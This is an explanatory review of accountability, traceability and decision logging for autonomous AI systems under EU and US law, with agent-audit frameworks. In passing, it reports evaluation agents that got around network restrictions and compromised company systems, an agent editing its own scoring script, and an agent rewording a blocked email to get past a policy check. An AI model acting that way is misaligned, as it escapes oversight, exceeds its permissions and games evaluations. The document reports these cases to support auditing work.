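# Traceability and accountability for autonomous decision systems in high-risk settings

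## What it takes to hold an autonomous system to account

An autonomous decision system is software or a machine that selects actions or makes decisions without a person approving each one. Examples include a bank's credit model that turns down applications on its own, a driverless car that brakes by itself, and a warehouse robot that plans its route past workers. Agents are a newer kind. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) defines an agent as a system that pursues a goal in a loop, making one decision after another and using tools such as a web browser or a program that executes code. Most agents run on a language model, a program trained to produce text. The provider is the organisation that develops a system and places it on the market. The deployer, often a different company, is the organisation that uses it.

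When an autonomous system injures someone or refuses them something, people want to know what it did, why it did that, whether a different choice would have changed the outcome, and who has to answer for it. Engineers and lawyers have developed separate methods for answering each question, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

### An actor, a forum and consequences

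Much of the writing on AI accountability borrows a definition from the study of government. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), written to help determine whether European officials were accountable to anyone, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a regulator, an accident investigator, a professional tribunal or a parliament. It can also be the people affected, though Bovens doubted that citizens' panels and interest groups always qualify, since many have no power to judge or sanction.

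The definition excludes much of what is called accountability. A company that publishes a report about its system is being open, but it is not answering to a particular forum that can question it. A company that explains itself only when it chooses to is excluded too, because it has no obligation to explain. Bovens also required that the actor could face consequences, because otherwise it is only supplying information. He preferred "consequences" to the narrower "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress for people without being able to penalise anyone.

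Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds the same parts in Clause 61 of Magna Carta. Twenty-five barons formed the forum, any four of them could bring a complaint to the king and claim redress, and the barons could enforce the charter by armed force. Kun argues that people affected by AI today are more like the landowners before 1215, because they have weak or no means of questioning the system's conduct, discussing it or imposing a sanction.

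Answerability is the part of accountability that consists of giving reasons and responding to questions. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) treats someone as answerable if others can require them to give reasons and respond to objections, and as accountable once an institution also provides for correction, withdrawal and the bearing of consequences. Usage varies. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, define accountability as answerability, while *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, uses "answerability" for the whole relationship, including consequences. The narrower sense is more useful for autonomous systems, because an organisation can build a great deal of answerability into its product without becoming accountable. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose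 that AI laboratories record a named person for every consequential decision, but they concede that the record gives only answerability and that the name is "decoration" if the record can change nothing.

Holding an autonomous system to account means holding people and organisations to account for what the system did, because the system itself cannot take the actor's place. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, assumes that only humans can be responsible agents. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, repeat the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's comparison to a bullet, which plays a causal part in a shooting but which nobody blames. They dislike the phrase "accountable algorithms" because it moves attention away from developers, owners and operators.

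The people held to account for a system need not be at fault. Cooper and colleagues point out that a forum may call on an organisation because it can explain the system, or because it has the money to compensate a victim. Novelli and colleagues give the example of strict liability, under which the law makes someone answer for a harm even if they were not morally responsible for it.

### High stakes and no one to question

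A setting is high-risk when a wrong decision can seriously damage someone's health, safety, livelihood or basic rights, as when a system misses a tumour, wrongly refuses a mortgage or moves a robot arm at the wrong moment. Some of these errors cannot be reversed. It also matters whether a person can override the decision, which the European Union's AI Act treats as a key criterion in assessing high-risk systems, according to *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026).

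When a loan officer, driver or doctor made the decision, a forum could question that person. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes how autonomous agents leave no such person to question. Someone working alongside an AI assistant watches the reasoning, checks the output and can later reconstruct the decision from memory. An autonomous agent starts when an event triggers it, finishes in seconds and passes its output to other software, so anything its operators did not arrange to store is lost. Agents also carry out long chains of actions that, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), may be hard to reconstruct afterwards.

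An incident at OpenAI shows how evidence of a system's actions can exist before anyone can account for them. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that between May and July 2026, agents in the company's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that should have stayed separate, and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July.

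Accountability is also difficult when so many people contribute to an outcome that an outsider cannot work out who should answer for it, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. Cooper and colleagues describe how this happens in machine learning. One group frames the task and picks the data, another chooses the type of model, and a third trains many versions and selects one. Any of them may build on a model that another company trained for general use. Bias can enter with the data and grow at a later stage. Making the final model's workings understandable helps with some of this, but it does not identify who made which choice.

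In health care, the people responsible for an AI system often work for different organisations. Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, count two or three in a typical case: whoever collects the data, the AI developer and the hospital. Each has its own overseers, but no body oversees the whole. The clinician usually carries the risk because they made the final decision. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) cites researcher Madeleine Elish's warning about such "moral crumple zones", in which the visible human operator takes the blame although effective control lay elsewhere.

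When many people contribute to an outcome (the problem of many hands), a forum can pursue the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, every member collectively, or each individual according to what that individual did. Bovens considered the individual approach the most morally adequate. Courts often pursue the organisation instead because they then do not need to identify individuals. Judging people by their contributions requires evidence of what each person did, and an automated process produces that evidence only if someone has designed it to.

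### Dividing up the questions

*An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who divided the work of accountability into establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to conduct and the reasons offered for it, and sanctioning what was inappropriate. Autonomous systems add a step between the first two, because the reasons for a model's output are not readily available. If a model refuses a small business's loan application, for example, someone has to work out why before assigning causality or responsibility.

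| Question | What a forum needs | In the case of the loan |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | A decision record: the inputs, versions, steps, rule applied, human interventions and outcome, stored when the decision was taken | The application data, the model version, the cut-off score in force that day, and whether an employee intervened |
| Why did the model produce that output? | A faithful explanation, meaning one that matches what actually determined the output | Which facts in the application pulled the score below the cut-off |
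| What difference did the decision make? | Causal analysis against a stated alternative | Whether the business would have survived with the loan |
| Was a duty broken, and who must answer? | A standard declared for the people or components involved, and a forum able to apply it | Whether the bank was allowed to use those facts, and whether the bank or the model's provider must answer |

People dispute the boundary between record and explanation most. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that test scores show only what an agent achieved, while "only logs reveal how and why". The claim has some merit, since an agent's log can contain its plans, tool calls and written reasoning. An investigator who reads that an agent edited its own scoring script, for example, has learned a lot about how it got a high score. But written reasoning is itself an output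 of the model. The log establishes that the model produced this reasoning before it acted, but investigators need a separate test to determine whether it matches what determined the action.

An explanation of a decision cannot replace a record of it. Two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input contributed to a single prediction. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) compared them with TRACE, a decision framework for robots that writes an audit record as it runs. LIME and SHAP scored zero on one of the paper's traceability measures because they keep no information from one decision to the next. Both were built for another purpose. TRACE also had a gap on this measure, because its record timed out in 5 of 500 decision cycles while the system was under heavy load.

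Causal analysis rests on two ideas, intervention and counterfactual. Unlike observation, an intervention sets one thing to a chosen value and lets whatever depends on it change. A bank may observe that applicants with landline telephones repay more often, but installing a landline in every applicant's home would probably not improve repayment, because the landline was only a sign of a settled household. Analysts can change an applicant's stated income and rerun the model to learn about the model, or grant loans to some borderline applicants and not to others to learn how the bank's decisions affect people's lives.

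A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a particular past case if one thing had been different and everything else, including chance, had stayed the same. For example, would a cyclist have escaped injury if the car had braked half a second earlier? The causal effect of the late braking is the difference between the actual outcome and the outcome with earlier braking. Comparing the late braking with a different alternative, such as steering left, might give a different effect, so anyone who reports an effect has to state which alternative they used.

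Which step is found to have caused an outcome can depend on how cause is defined. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, simulated a simple agent in which one step retrieved information and a later step acted on it. When cause was assigned to the step at which the outcome became inevitable, the later step was picked in all 60 runs. When it was assigned to the step whose own action made the difference, the retrieval step was picked in 52 of them. Mahale considers both answers defensible, so an investigator who reports only that "step three caused it" leaves unclear which definition they used.

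Finding what caused a harm does not establish whether anyone failed in a duty. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that its developers expect to be right 94% of the time. It achieves that rate in use, but misses a patient's cancer. The developers can call the miss an expected error, and statistically they are correct. But examining the model cannot settle whether 94% was good enough to use the system on patients. Someone has to have declared what level of performance the developers owed, and someone else has to be in a position to hold them to it.

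### When one answer is good and the rest are missing

A decision can be fully logged and still be impossible to explain. Suppose a hospital's system moves a patient to the back of the queue for a scan. The hospital has stored every measurement, the model version, the score and the time, and staff can reproduce the score from the same inputs. If the model is a large neural network combining hundreds of measurements, staff may still be unable to tell the patient why they were moved. Conversely, a person can demand an explanation when nobody has kept the records needed to check it. EU law currently allows this by accident, because its rules take effect at different times. Mahale points out that a right to an explanation has applied since August 2026, while the logging duty for the high-risk systems concerned does not apply until December 2027.

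Suppose a driverless car brakes late because its software classified a cyclist as a road sign, and engineers' tests confirm that this explanation is faithful. If the cyclist had swerved out so close to the car that no braking could have prevented the collision, the error explains the car's behaviour but made no difference to the injury. The error may still be a breach, because a provider can have a duty to fix such errors even when a particular one hurts nobody.

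In a third case, by contrast, a warehouse robot carrying a pallet stops suddenly because a worker has stepped in front of it, and the load slides off and injures a second worker. The record is complete, the explanation is faithful, and the stop caused the injury, but the robot was right to stop for a person. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) similarly separates being answerable from being blameworthy, holding that the responsible person owes an answer first and that a good justification denies any fault. Rosenbacke and colleagues likewise want reviews to judge the decision and not its outcome, and they mention the surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. A labour inspector would still ask who decided that the pallet needed no straps, which would shift the inquiry from the robot to the deployer's managers.

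### Neighbouring terms

Several terms in this field overlap, and organisations often use them interchangeably. In *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (2022), Williams, Cloete and colleagues use "transparency" to mean that relevant information about a system's existence and workings is available without anyone having to extract it. Explainability also requires the operator to select from that information and give a meaningful account to a particular person.

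A decision is traceable if people can follow records from it back to its inputs, its components and the people responsible. Tracing a decision does not include judging what the records show. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) separates how things relate from whether the evidence available at the time justified going ahead, and observes that only the second question can be answered "no". Auditability also requires someone with the authority to examine the records. The *Singapore Consensus* defines it for agents as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify what the agent decided and did, both during the run and afterwards.

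Liability concerns legal consequences, such as who must pay damages, and it varies between jurisdictions. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* distinguishes liability from moral responsibility and professional accountability. After a misdiagnosis, for example, a hospital might owe compensation even though a disciplinary tribunal clears the doctor.

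## What the law requires to be recorded, explained and investigated

A company that builds a credit model or a warehouse robot has to find out early what the law can require it to explain, because it cannot go back and record past decisions. In the European Union, most duties to record decisions and investigate failures come from the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets requirements for AI systems according to their risk. Data protection law adds a right to an explanation, and product liability law helps injured people obtain evidence. Cars and consumer credit have their own, more precise rules on what a company must record or disclose.

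The AI Act has two groups of high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and remote biometric identification (recognising people from a distance, for example by their faces). Annex I lists product laws, such as those for medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system belongs to the Annex I group if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent safety assessment before sale.

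### The dates that apply

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk duties, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the first three sections of Chapter III. These sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the technical requirements, and the obligations of providers and deployers. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the same dates. *LAAF* describes most high-risk duties as having applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers literature up to March 2026, so its date probably reflects the law before the amendment.

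Lawmakers gave two reasons for the delay: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

The amendment also widened an exemption for existing systems. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the new starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers a type and model rather than individual units, so a provider that has lawfully sold one unit can keep selling identical ones. A bank could therefore introduce a credit model in November 2027 and run it for years without the logging that the Act requires of a model introduced a month later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. How long other systems stay exempt will depend largely on how much retraining counts as a significant design change,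 since some companies update their models every few weeks.

The amending regulation moved machinery, including industrial robots, into a part of Annex I to which most of the Act does not apply directly. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, including logging, log retention by providers and incident reporting, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The articles it has to match do not include Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, so a warehouse that runs a robot may have no equivalent duty to keep its logs. Cars are in the same part of Annex I, and vehicle rules set their recording requirements. For medical devices and other products that remain under the Act, the Commission can reduce the logging and documentation duties where the product's own law gives equal protection.

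### Logs with almost no required content

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor the system in use.

*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) prescribes minimum log content only for remote biometric identification. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list does not include the software version or the similarity score that counted as a match. It also does not cover searches that found nobody, so someone whom the system wrongly failed to recognise might find no trace of the search.

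The Act prescribes no minimum log content for credit, recruitment, education and every other use in Annex III. Mahale argues that a provider could log enough for all three purposes and still be unable to tell which retrieval, tool call or model step determined a contested decision. A log of response times, error rates and average scores would help a bank notice that its credit model had begun to drift, but it would be of little use to an applicant asking why they were refused credit.

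The Act's documentation duty does not fill the gap. Annex IV requires a description of how the system's software components feed into each other, but the provider writes it before the system goes on sale, so it covers the general design and not any particular decision. Mahale also searched the Act's documentation and record-keeping provisions for terms related to agents. He found no use of "agent", "orchestration" or "reasoning", and one use of "traceability", without a definition. In response, Mahale drafted a specification of what an agent's record should contain.

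A single list of fields would suit few of the uses in Annex III, which range from exam marking to border control, so there is a case for leaving the content of the records open. The Act requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose and relies on technical standards for the detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one written at the Commission's request and listed in the Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

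So far the standards have not specified what to record. Mahale found that the record-keeping passage in M/613, the Commission's request to the European standards bodies, only requires them to cover everything in Article 12, though the regulation relies on the standards for that detail. A draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, was open for comment until 20 August 2026 and may be more specific. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a separate project on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. Mahale found no harmonised standard for the Act in the Official Journal as of September 2026, so providers designing a log at that point had no official list of fields to follow.

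### Keeping logs and handing them over

The Act requires much longer retention for technical documentation than for logs, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep logs for at least six months. An applicant refused a mortgage in January might learn in September that the bank's model misread their income. By then, the bank may have deleted the log of the refusal, though the provider must keep the description of the model's design for years.

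Six months is only the minimum for keeping logs, and the period has to suit the system's purpose. An applicant could argue that a lender should keep a mortgage model's logs for longer because people discover errors late. But data protection law limits how long companies may keep personal data, which can require a shorter period. Banks and other regulated financial firms must keep their logs with the records that financial services law already requires, so their retention period may be longer.

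Both articles cover only logs under the company's own control, which is a serious limitation for agents. An agent that handles insurance claims might run on one company's language model, search another's database and send payments through a third. Each company may hold part of the history, and Article 12 does not require anyone to combine the parts. Article 25(4) partly remedies this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A provider could use that agreement to obtain its suppliers' logs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from this requirement unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

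Article 21 lets a competent authority obtain the logs from the provider by making a reasoned request. The authority must keep what it receives confidential, and affected people have no equivalent right to the logs. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can request documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. That regulator can also examine training data and, if documents and data prove insufficient, source code, but it cannot recover events that the provider never logged.

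### Investigating serious incidents

Article 73 comes closest to requiring someone to find out what caused a harm. It covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so a recruitment system that unlawfully discriminates could trigger the same duty as a machine that injures someone.

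The provider must report the incident to the market surveillance authority once it has established that the AI system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The provider normally has at most 15 days from when it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident, but only ten days if someone has died and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. Under Article 73(6), the provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

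The ban on altering the system protects important evidence, because a provider that retrained a faulty model straight after an accident could make the fault impossible to reproduce. But the ban applies only to the provider, so a deployer that reinstalls the software to restart a production line could destroy the same evidence. Article 73 also does not specify which records the investigation should use or what counts as a cause. As Mahale's simulated agent showed, two reasonable definitions of cause can point to different steps. The provider is also the first to investigate, although it has the most to lose from the findings.

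The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on the article, but the Commission only opened a consultation on a draft that September, according to the law firm Freshfields' briefing *EU AI Act unpacked 30* (2025). In the draft, the European Commission (2025) presents incident reporting partly as a way to make providers, and to some extent users, take responsibility for their systems.

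The 2026 amendment did not postpone Chapter IX of the Act, which contains Article 73. It did postpone Article 26, which requires deployers to tell the provider about a serious incident. Providers often learn about incidents from their customers, but until December 2027 the Act does not oblige those customers to report them.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when they are affected by a decision that a deployer based on the output of an Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, as worded on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page *Article 86*. Systems for critical infrastructure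 are exempt.

Mahale points out that the article covers the system's role and the substance of the decision but not how the system produced its output. The duty also falls on the deployer, although the provider usually knows more about the model. On this reading, a bank could meet the duty by explaining that its model produced a score below the cut-off and that bank policy was to refuse. The reading works best when an employee weighs the score against other evidence. If the system decides alone, the decision may have no elements apart from what the model did with the application, and an explanation that left this out would hardly be meaningful.

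Mahale dates the right to 2 August 2026 because Article 86, like Article 73, is in Chapter IX. That is the date in the text, but it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right yet. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk with some exemptions, does not apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which includes credit scoring, and that lawmakers did not change the article's date when they revised the timetable.

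The exemption for existing systems gives the bank a better argument. Article 111(2) limits the application of the whole regulation, except its list of prohibited practices, for both deployers and providers. Every credit model in use today went on the market before December 2027. Read literally, Article 86 gives nobody an enforceable right against a deployer until 2 December 2027. After that, it covers only new or significantly redesigned systems, plus those of public authorities from 2030. The same reasoning would suspend the duty to investigate incidents.

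A court might reject this reading because it would leave the August 2026 date with almost no effect. The recital explaining the exemption also describes it as giving providers enough time, which is a weak reason to deny people a right against deployers. It would be unwise for deployers to count on the exemption or for applicants to rely on Article 86 alone.

Since May 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone, as autonomous decision systems typically do. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU Court of Justice extended this to credit agencies, ruling that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide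 a right to an explanation, so it mainly adds coverage of decisions in which an employee uses the system's output.

In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the Court explained what the GDPR right involves. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a company might tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court,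 which then decides how much the person may see.

The Court required an explanation of the principles "actually applied", which rules out a plausible explanation that does not match the model's behaviour. But it did not prescribe a test for telling whether an explanation matches. The customer also has to know that an automated system was involved before they can ask about it. The GDPR already requires organisations to tell people about such automated decisions, but the AI Act's broader duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped decide about them starts only in December 2027.

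Companies have weaker protection than individuals. The GDPR covers personal data, and Annex III covers credit scoring only of natural persons. A small business refused a loan by an automated system may therefore have neither right, unless its owner trades as an individual.

### Liability for defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage caused by defects in their products. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses, such as those from a refused loan.

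A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to comply, or if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction or a breach of mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage suffered. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind. For very complex products, a claimant who would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its effect may only have to show that the defect or effect is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions.

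Under these rules, poor records can count against a defendant in court. According to the directive's recitals, for example, a court can presume that a product is defective if it lacks the logging that EU law requires. However, many AI products have no such requirement until the AI Act's logging duties begin. Logs may also be gone before a claim is brought, because an injured person generally has three years to sue but a deployer may delete its logs after six months.

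### Two regimes that are more specific

Rules for automated driving show what fixed record content looks like. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver steering. Each car must carry a data storage system for automated driving, which records a set list of events. They include:

- switching the system on or off, and how the driver switched it off
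- a request for the driver to take over, and the reason for it
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre
- a detected collision
- a severe failure of the system or the vehicle.

Each entry has a date and time, and investigators must be able to identify the software version. The UN's forum for vehicle rules scheduled a broader regulation on automated driving for adoption in June 2026.

The list helps settle the dispute its drafters expected, over whether the driver or the car was in control. Investigators can establish, for example, that the car asked the driver to take over at 14:03:10 and that the driver switched the system off four seconds later. A separate event data recorder stores details such as speed and braking for the last seconds before a crash. But the list does not require a record of what the sensors detected or how the software classified it. If a car brakes late because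 its software classified a cyclist as a road sign, investigators can establish from the mandatory record that the system was driving, but not why it braked late.

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit to a consumer must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and the rule's official commentary suggests that more than four are unlikely to help. Business applicants can also obtain reasons, although the procedure is less strict for larger firms. Lenders must keep the application, and the information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months, or generally 12 months for business credit.

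Regulation B entitles a refused applicant to a more usable answer than Article 12 or Article 86 guarantees, and it requires lenders to keep the evidence long enough for someone to check it. But an applicant who is told "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" still does not know how much more income was needed, and cannot tell from this whether the lender's method of extracting reasons from a complex model found the right ones.

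### Duties, dates and the questions they serve

| Duty | Who owes it | Question it serves | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logging (AI Act, Article 12) | Provider | What happened? | 2 December 2027 for Annex III; 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| Keep logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26(6)) | Provider and deployer, for logs they control | What happened? | Same dates |
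| Keep technical documentation for ten years (Article 18) | Provider | Did the design meet the required standard? | Same dates |
| Give authorities access to logs (Article 21) | Provider | What happened, and was a duty broken? | Same dates |
| Report and investigate serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider | What happened, and what caused it? | 2 August 2026, but the exemption for existing systems may delay its effect |
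| Explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision (Article 86) | Deployer | What part did the system play, and to some extent why? | 2 August 2026, with the same doubt |
| Explain an automated decision (GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22) | Organisation responsible for the decision or score | Why did the system produce that result? | 25 May 2018 |
| Disclose evidence in a product liability claim | Manufacturer, by court order | Was the product defective, and did the defect cause the damage? | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
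| Record automated driving events (UN Regulation No. 157) | Vehicle manufacturer | What happened, and who was driving? | January 2021 |
| Give reasons for refusing credit (US Regulation B) | Lender | Why was the answer no? | 1970s |

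## Deciding what a decision record must contain

The AI Act leaves most log content open, so the engineers who design a system largely decide what an investigator can later find out. Several groups of researchers recommend that engineers first ask who might demand an account of a decision and what that person would want to know, and then store the information needed to answer. The other option is to store what the software already produces, such as response times and error codes.

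### From questions to fields

How much a decision record must contain depends on how traceability is defined. Azarang quotes the software engineering standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, which defines it as the degree to which someone can establish relationships between items such as requirements, system elements and tests. A log that links a loan refusal to a model version meets that definition. Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) says traceability should also show how people built the system, for what purpose, and why it behaves as it does. To meet Kroll's requirements, a bank would also need to record why it chose its cut-off score.

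*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) turns the idea into a procedure called reviewability. It divides a system's life into four stages (commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation) and twelve steps. At each step, the organisation works out who might have to answer to which person or body, and chooses records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to that person or body. For example, a regulator checking for discrimination might need details of the training data, while a refused applicant needs to know which income figure the bank used.

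Cobbe and colleagues want the record of each decision to include the inputs and outputs, what the system displayed to staff, and whatever staff typed in or decided themselves. They insist on recording what actually happened, because daily practice tends to differ from the manual. Engineers may leave out what staff saw and did because they don't realise anyone will need it. But recording everything would give reviewers too much to sift through.

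*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) deals with decisions that depend on several organisations. It proposes recording the chain of inputs that led to a decision and the effects that followed, because companies usually can't track data once it passes to another company or system. Suppose a phone company wrongly reports an unpaid bill to a credit agency, which passes the report to a bank. A customer refused credit can trace the error only if the bank stored the report's source and date as well as the amount. The customer can then go to the agency, whose own records should lead to the phone company. The bank should also record where it sent its decision, so that it can correct any copies.

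Robots raise the same problem with far more data. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed fitting them with the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) supported the proposal but left open what the box should record, how often, over what period and with what privacy protection. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) listed sensor data such as sampled camera images and sound, commands to the motors, the actual positions of the joints, and the software's high-level decisions. With both the commands and the positions, an investigator can tell a bad decision from a jammed motor.

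*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a draft open standard that specifies the record field by field. The draft requires the name and contact details of the person responsible for the robot, but makes the robot's decision, the reason for it, and all sensor and motor readings optional. Some flexibility is sensible because robots carry different sensors. But an operational record could conform while containing little more than the time and a checksum, a number used to detect copying errors, and an investigator could not learn from such a record why the robot moved.

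### Recording the reasons at the time

A rule in American courts shows why reasons belong in the record from the start. Since *SEC v. Chenery* in 1943, courts have judged a government agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, follows the rule to a 2020 judgment in which the Supreme Court treated reasons supplied later as suspect "post hoc rationalization". An agency may elaborate on its original reasons but may not add new ones. The Court said the rule makes agencies accountable and spares their opponents from having to respond to changing reasons.

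The same worry applies to machine learning. A bank accused of discrimination could search the hundreds of inputs to its credit model for an innocuous one that correlates with refusal, and it would probably find one. Brandes points out that a reader cannot tell an accurate record written a year after the decision from a rationalisation. Rerunning a stored model on stored inputs is less suspect than asking an employee to remember, provided the bank chose its explanation method beforehand and did not try several.

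English law puts less weight on reasons. Cobbe and colleagues explain that public bodies have no general duty to give them. Courts mainly examine whether officials considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, and whether they made the decision themselves. A record for that kind of review must list the facts used and show that an official exercised judgement. Cobbe and colleagues apply this way of reviewing decision processes to the private sector, but do not propose that companies meet the legal standards for public bodies.

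### Five conditions for auditing an agent

An agent's record has to cover a sequence of actions, often by several components. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) start from the verdict an auditor would want to reach. The verdict includes the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and how well the evidence is protected. Each part depends on a different condition, and the researchers measure each condition in two ways.

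| Condition | What the auditor needs | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | A usable record of each relevant action | Action coverage rate: the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity: for those actions, the average share of the necessary fields that the record preserves |
| Lifecycle coverage | The phases of the run, including retries, approvals and handovers | Lifecycle phase coverage: the share of phases that the record reveals. Gap burden: the total length of the missing phases |
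| Policy checkability | Enough information to determine compliance | Structural policy decidability rate: the share of policies that the record can settle. Audit detection latency: the time from a violation until the record allows someone to establish it |
| Responsibility attribution | The chain from the component that acted back to whoever started the task | Attribution completeness: the share of actions with a full chain. Attribution chain depth: the average number of links recovered |
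| Evidence integrity | Protection against alteration | Integrity strength: four levels, from no protection to digital signatures. Verification cost: the time needed to check the record |

Using two measures for each condition reveals flaws that a single measure can miss. Suppose an agent queries a database ten times, and an auditor needs five fields for each query: the time, the tool, the search terms, the result and the caller. A log that lists all ten queries but stores only the time and the tool has an action coverage rate of 10/10, or 1, but a record fidelity of 2/5, or 0.4. Despite its name, record fidelity measures only whether the fields are present, not whether their contents are accurate. Similarly, a log that covers nine of ten phases might have missed one step or a thousand, and only the gap burden distinguishes these cases.

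Recording an action's full lifecycle can change how an auditor interprets it. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent rewrites it and obtains human approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy or found a way around it.

Recording most of this information need not slow an agent much. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a program built by members of their group. It intercepts each tool call before it runs and stores the tool's name, arguments, output, time and policy decision. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. But Aegis did not record the full chain of delegation behind each call, only the component that made the call and its session. Nian and colleagues have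 not yet measured all five conditions on one working system, and they offer no guidance on what scores would be good enough.

### How one missing field defeats a policy

Nian and colleagues also prove a proposition about machine-checkable policies. Suppose a bank lets an agent send loan offers but requires a loan officer to first approve any offer above €50,000. To check whether an offer complied, an auditor needs to know its amount, when the agent sent it, and who approved it and when. The bank's log records the time, tool, customer number, amount and model version for every step, but it has no approval field, so the auditor cannot use the log alone to check offers above €50,000.

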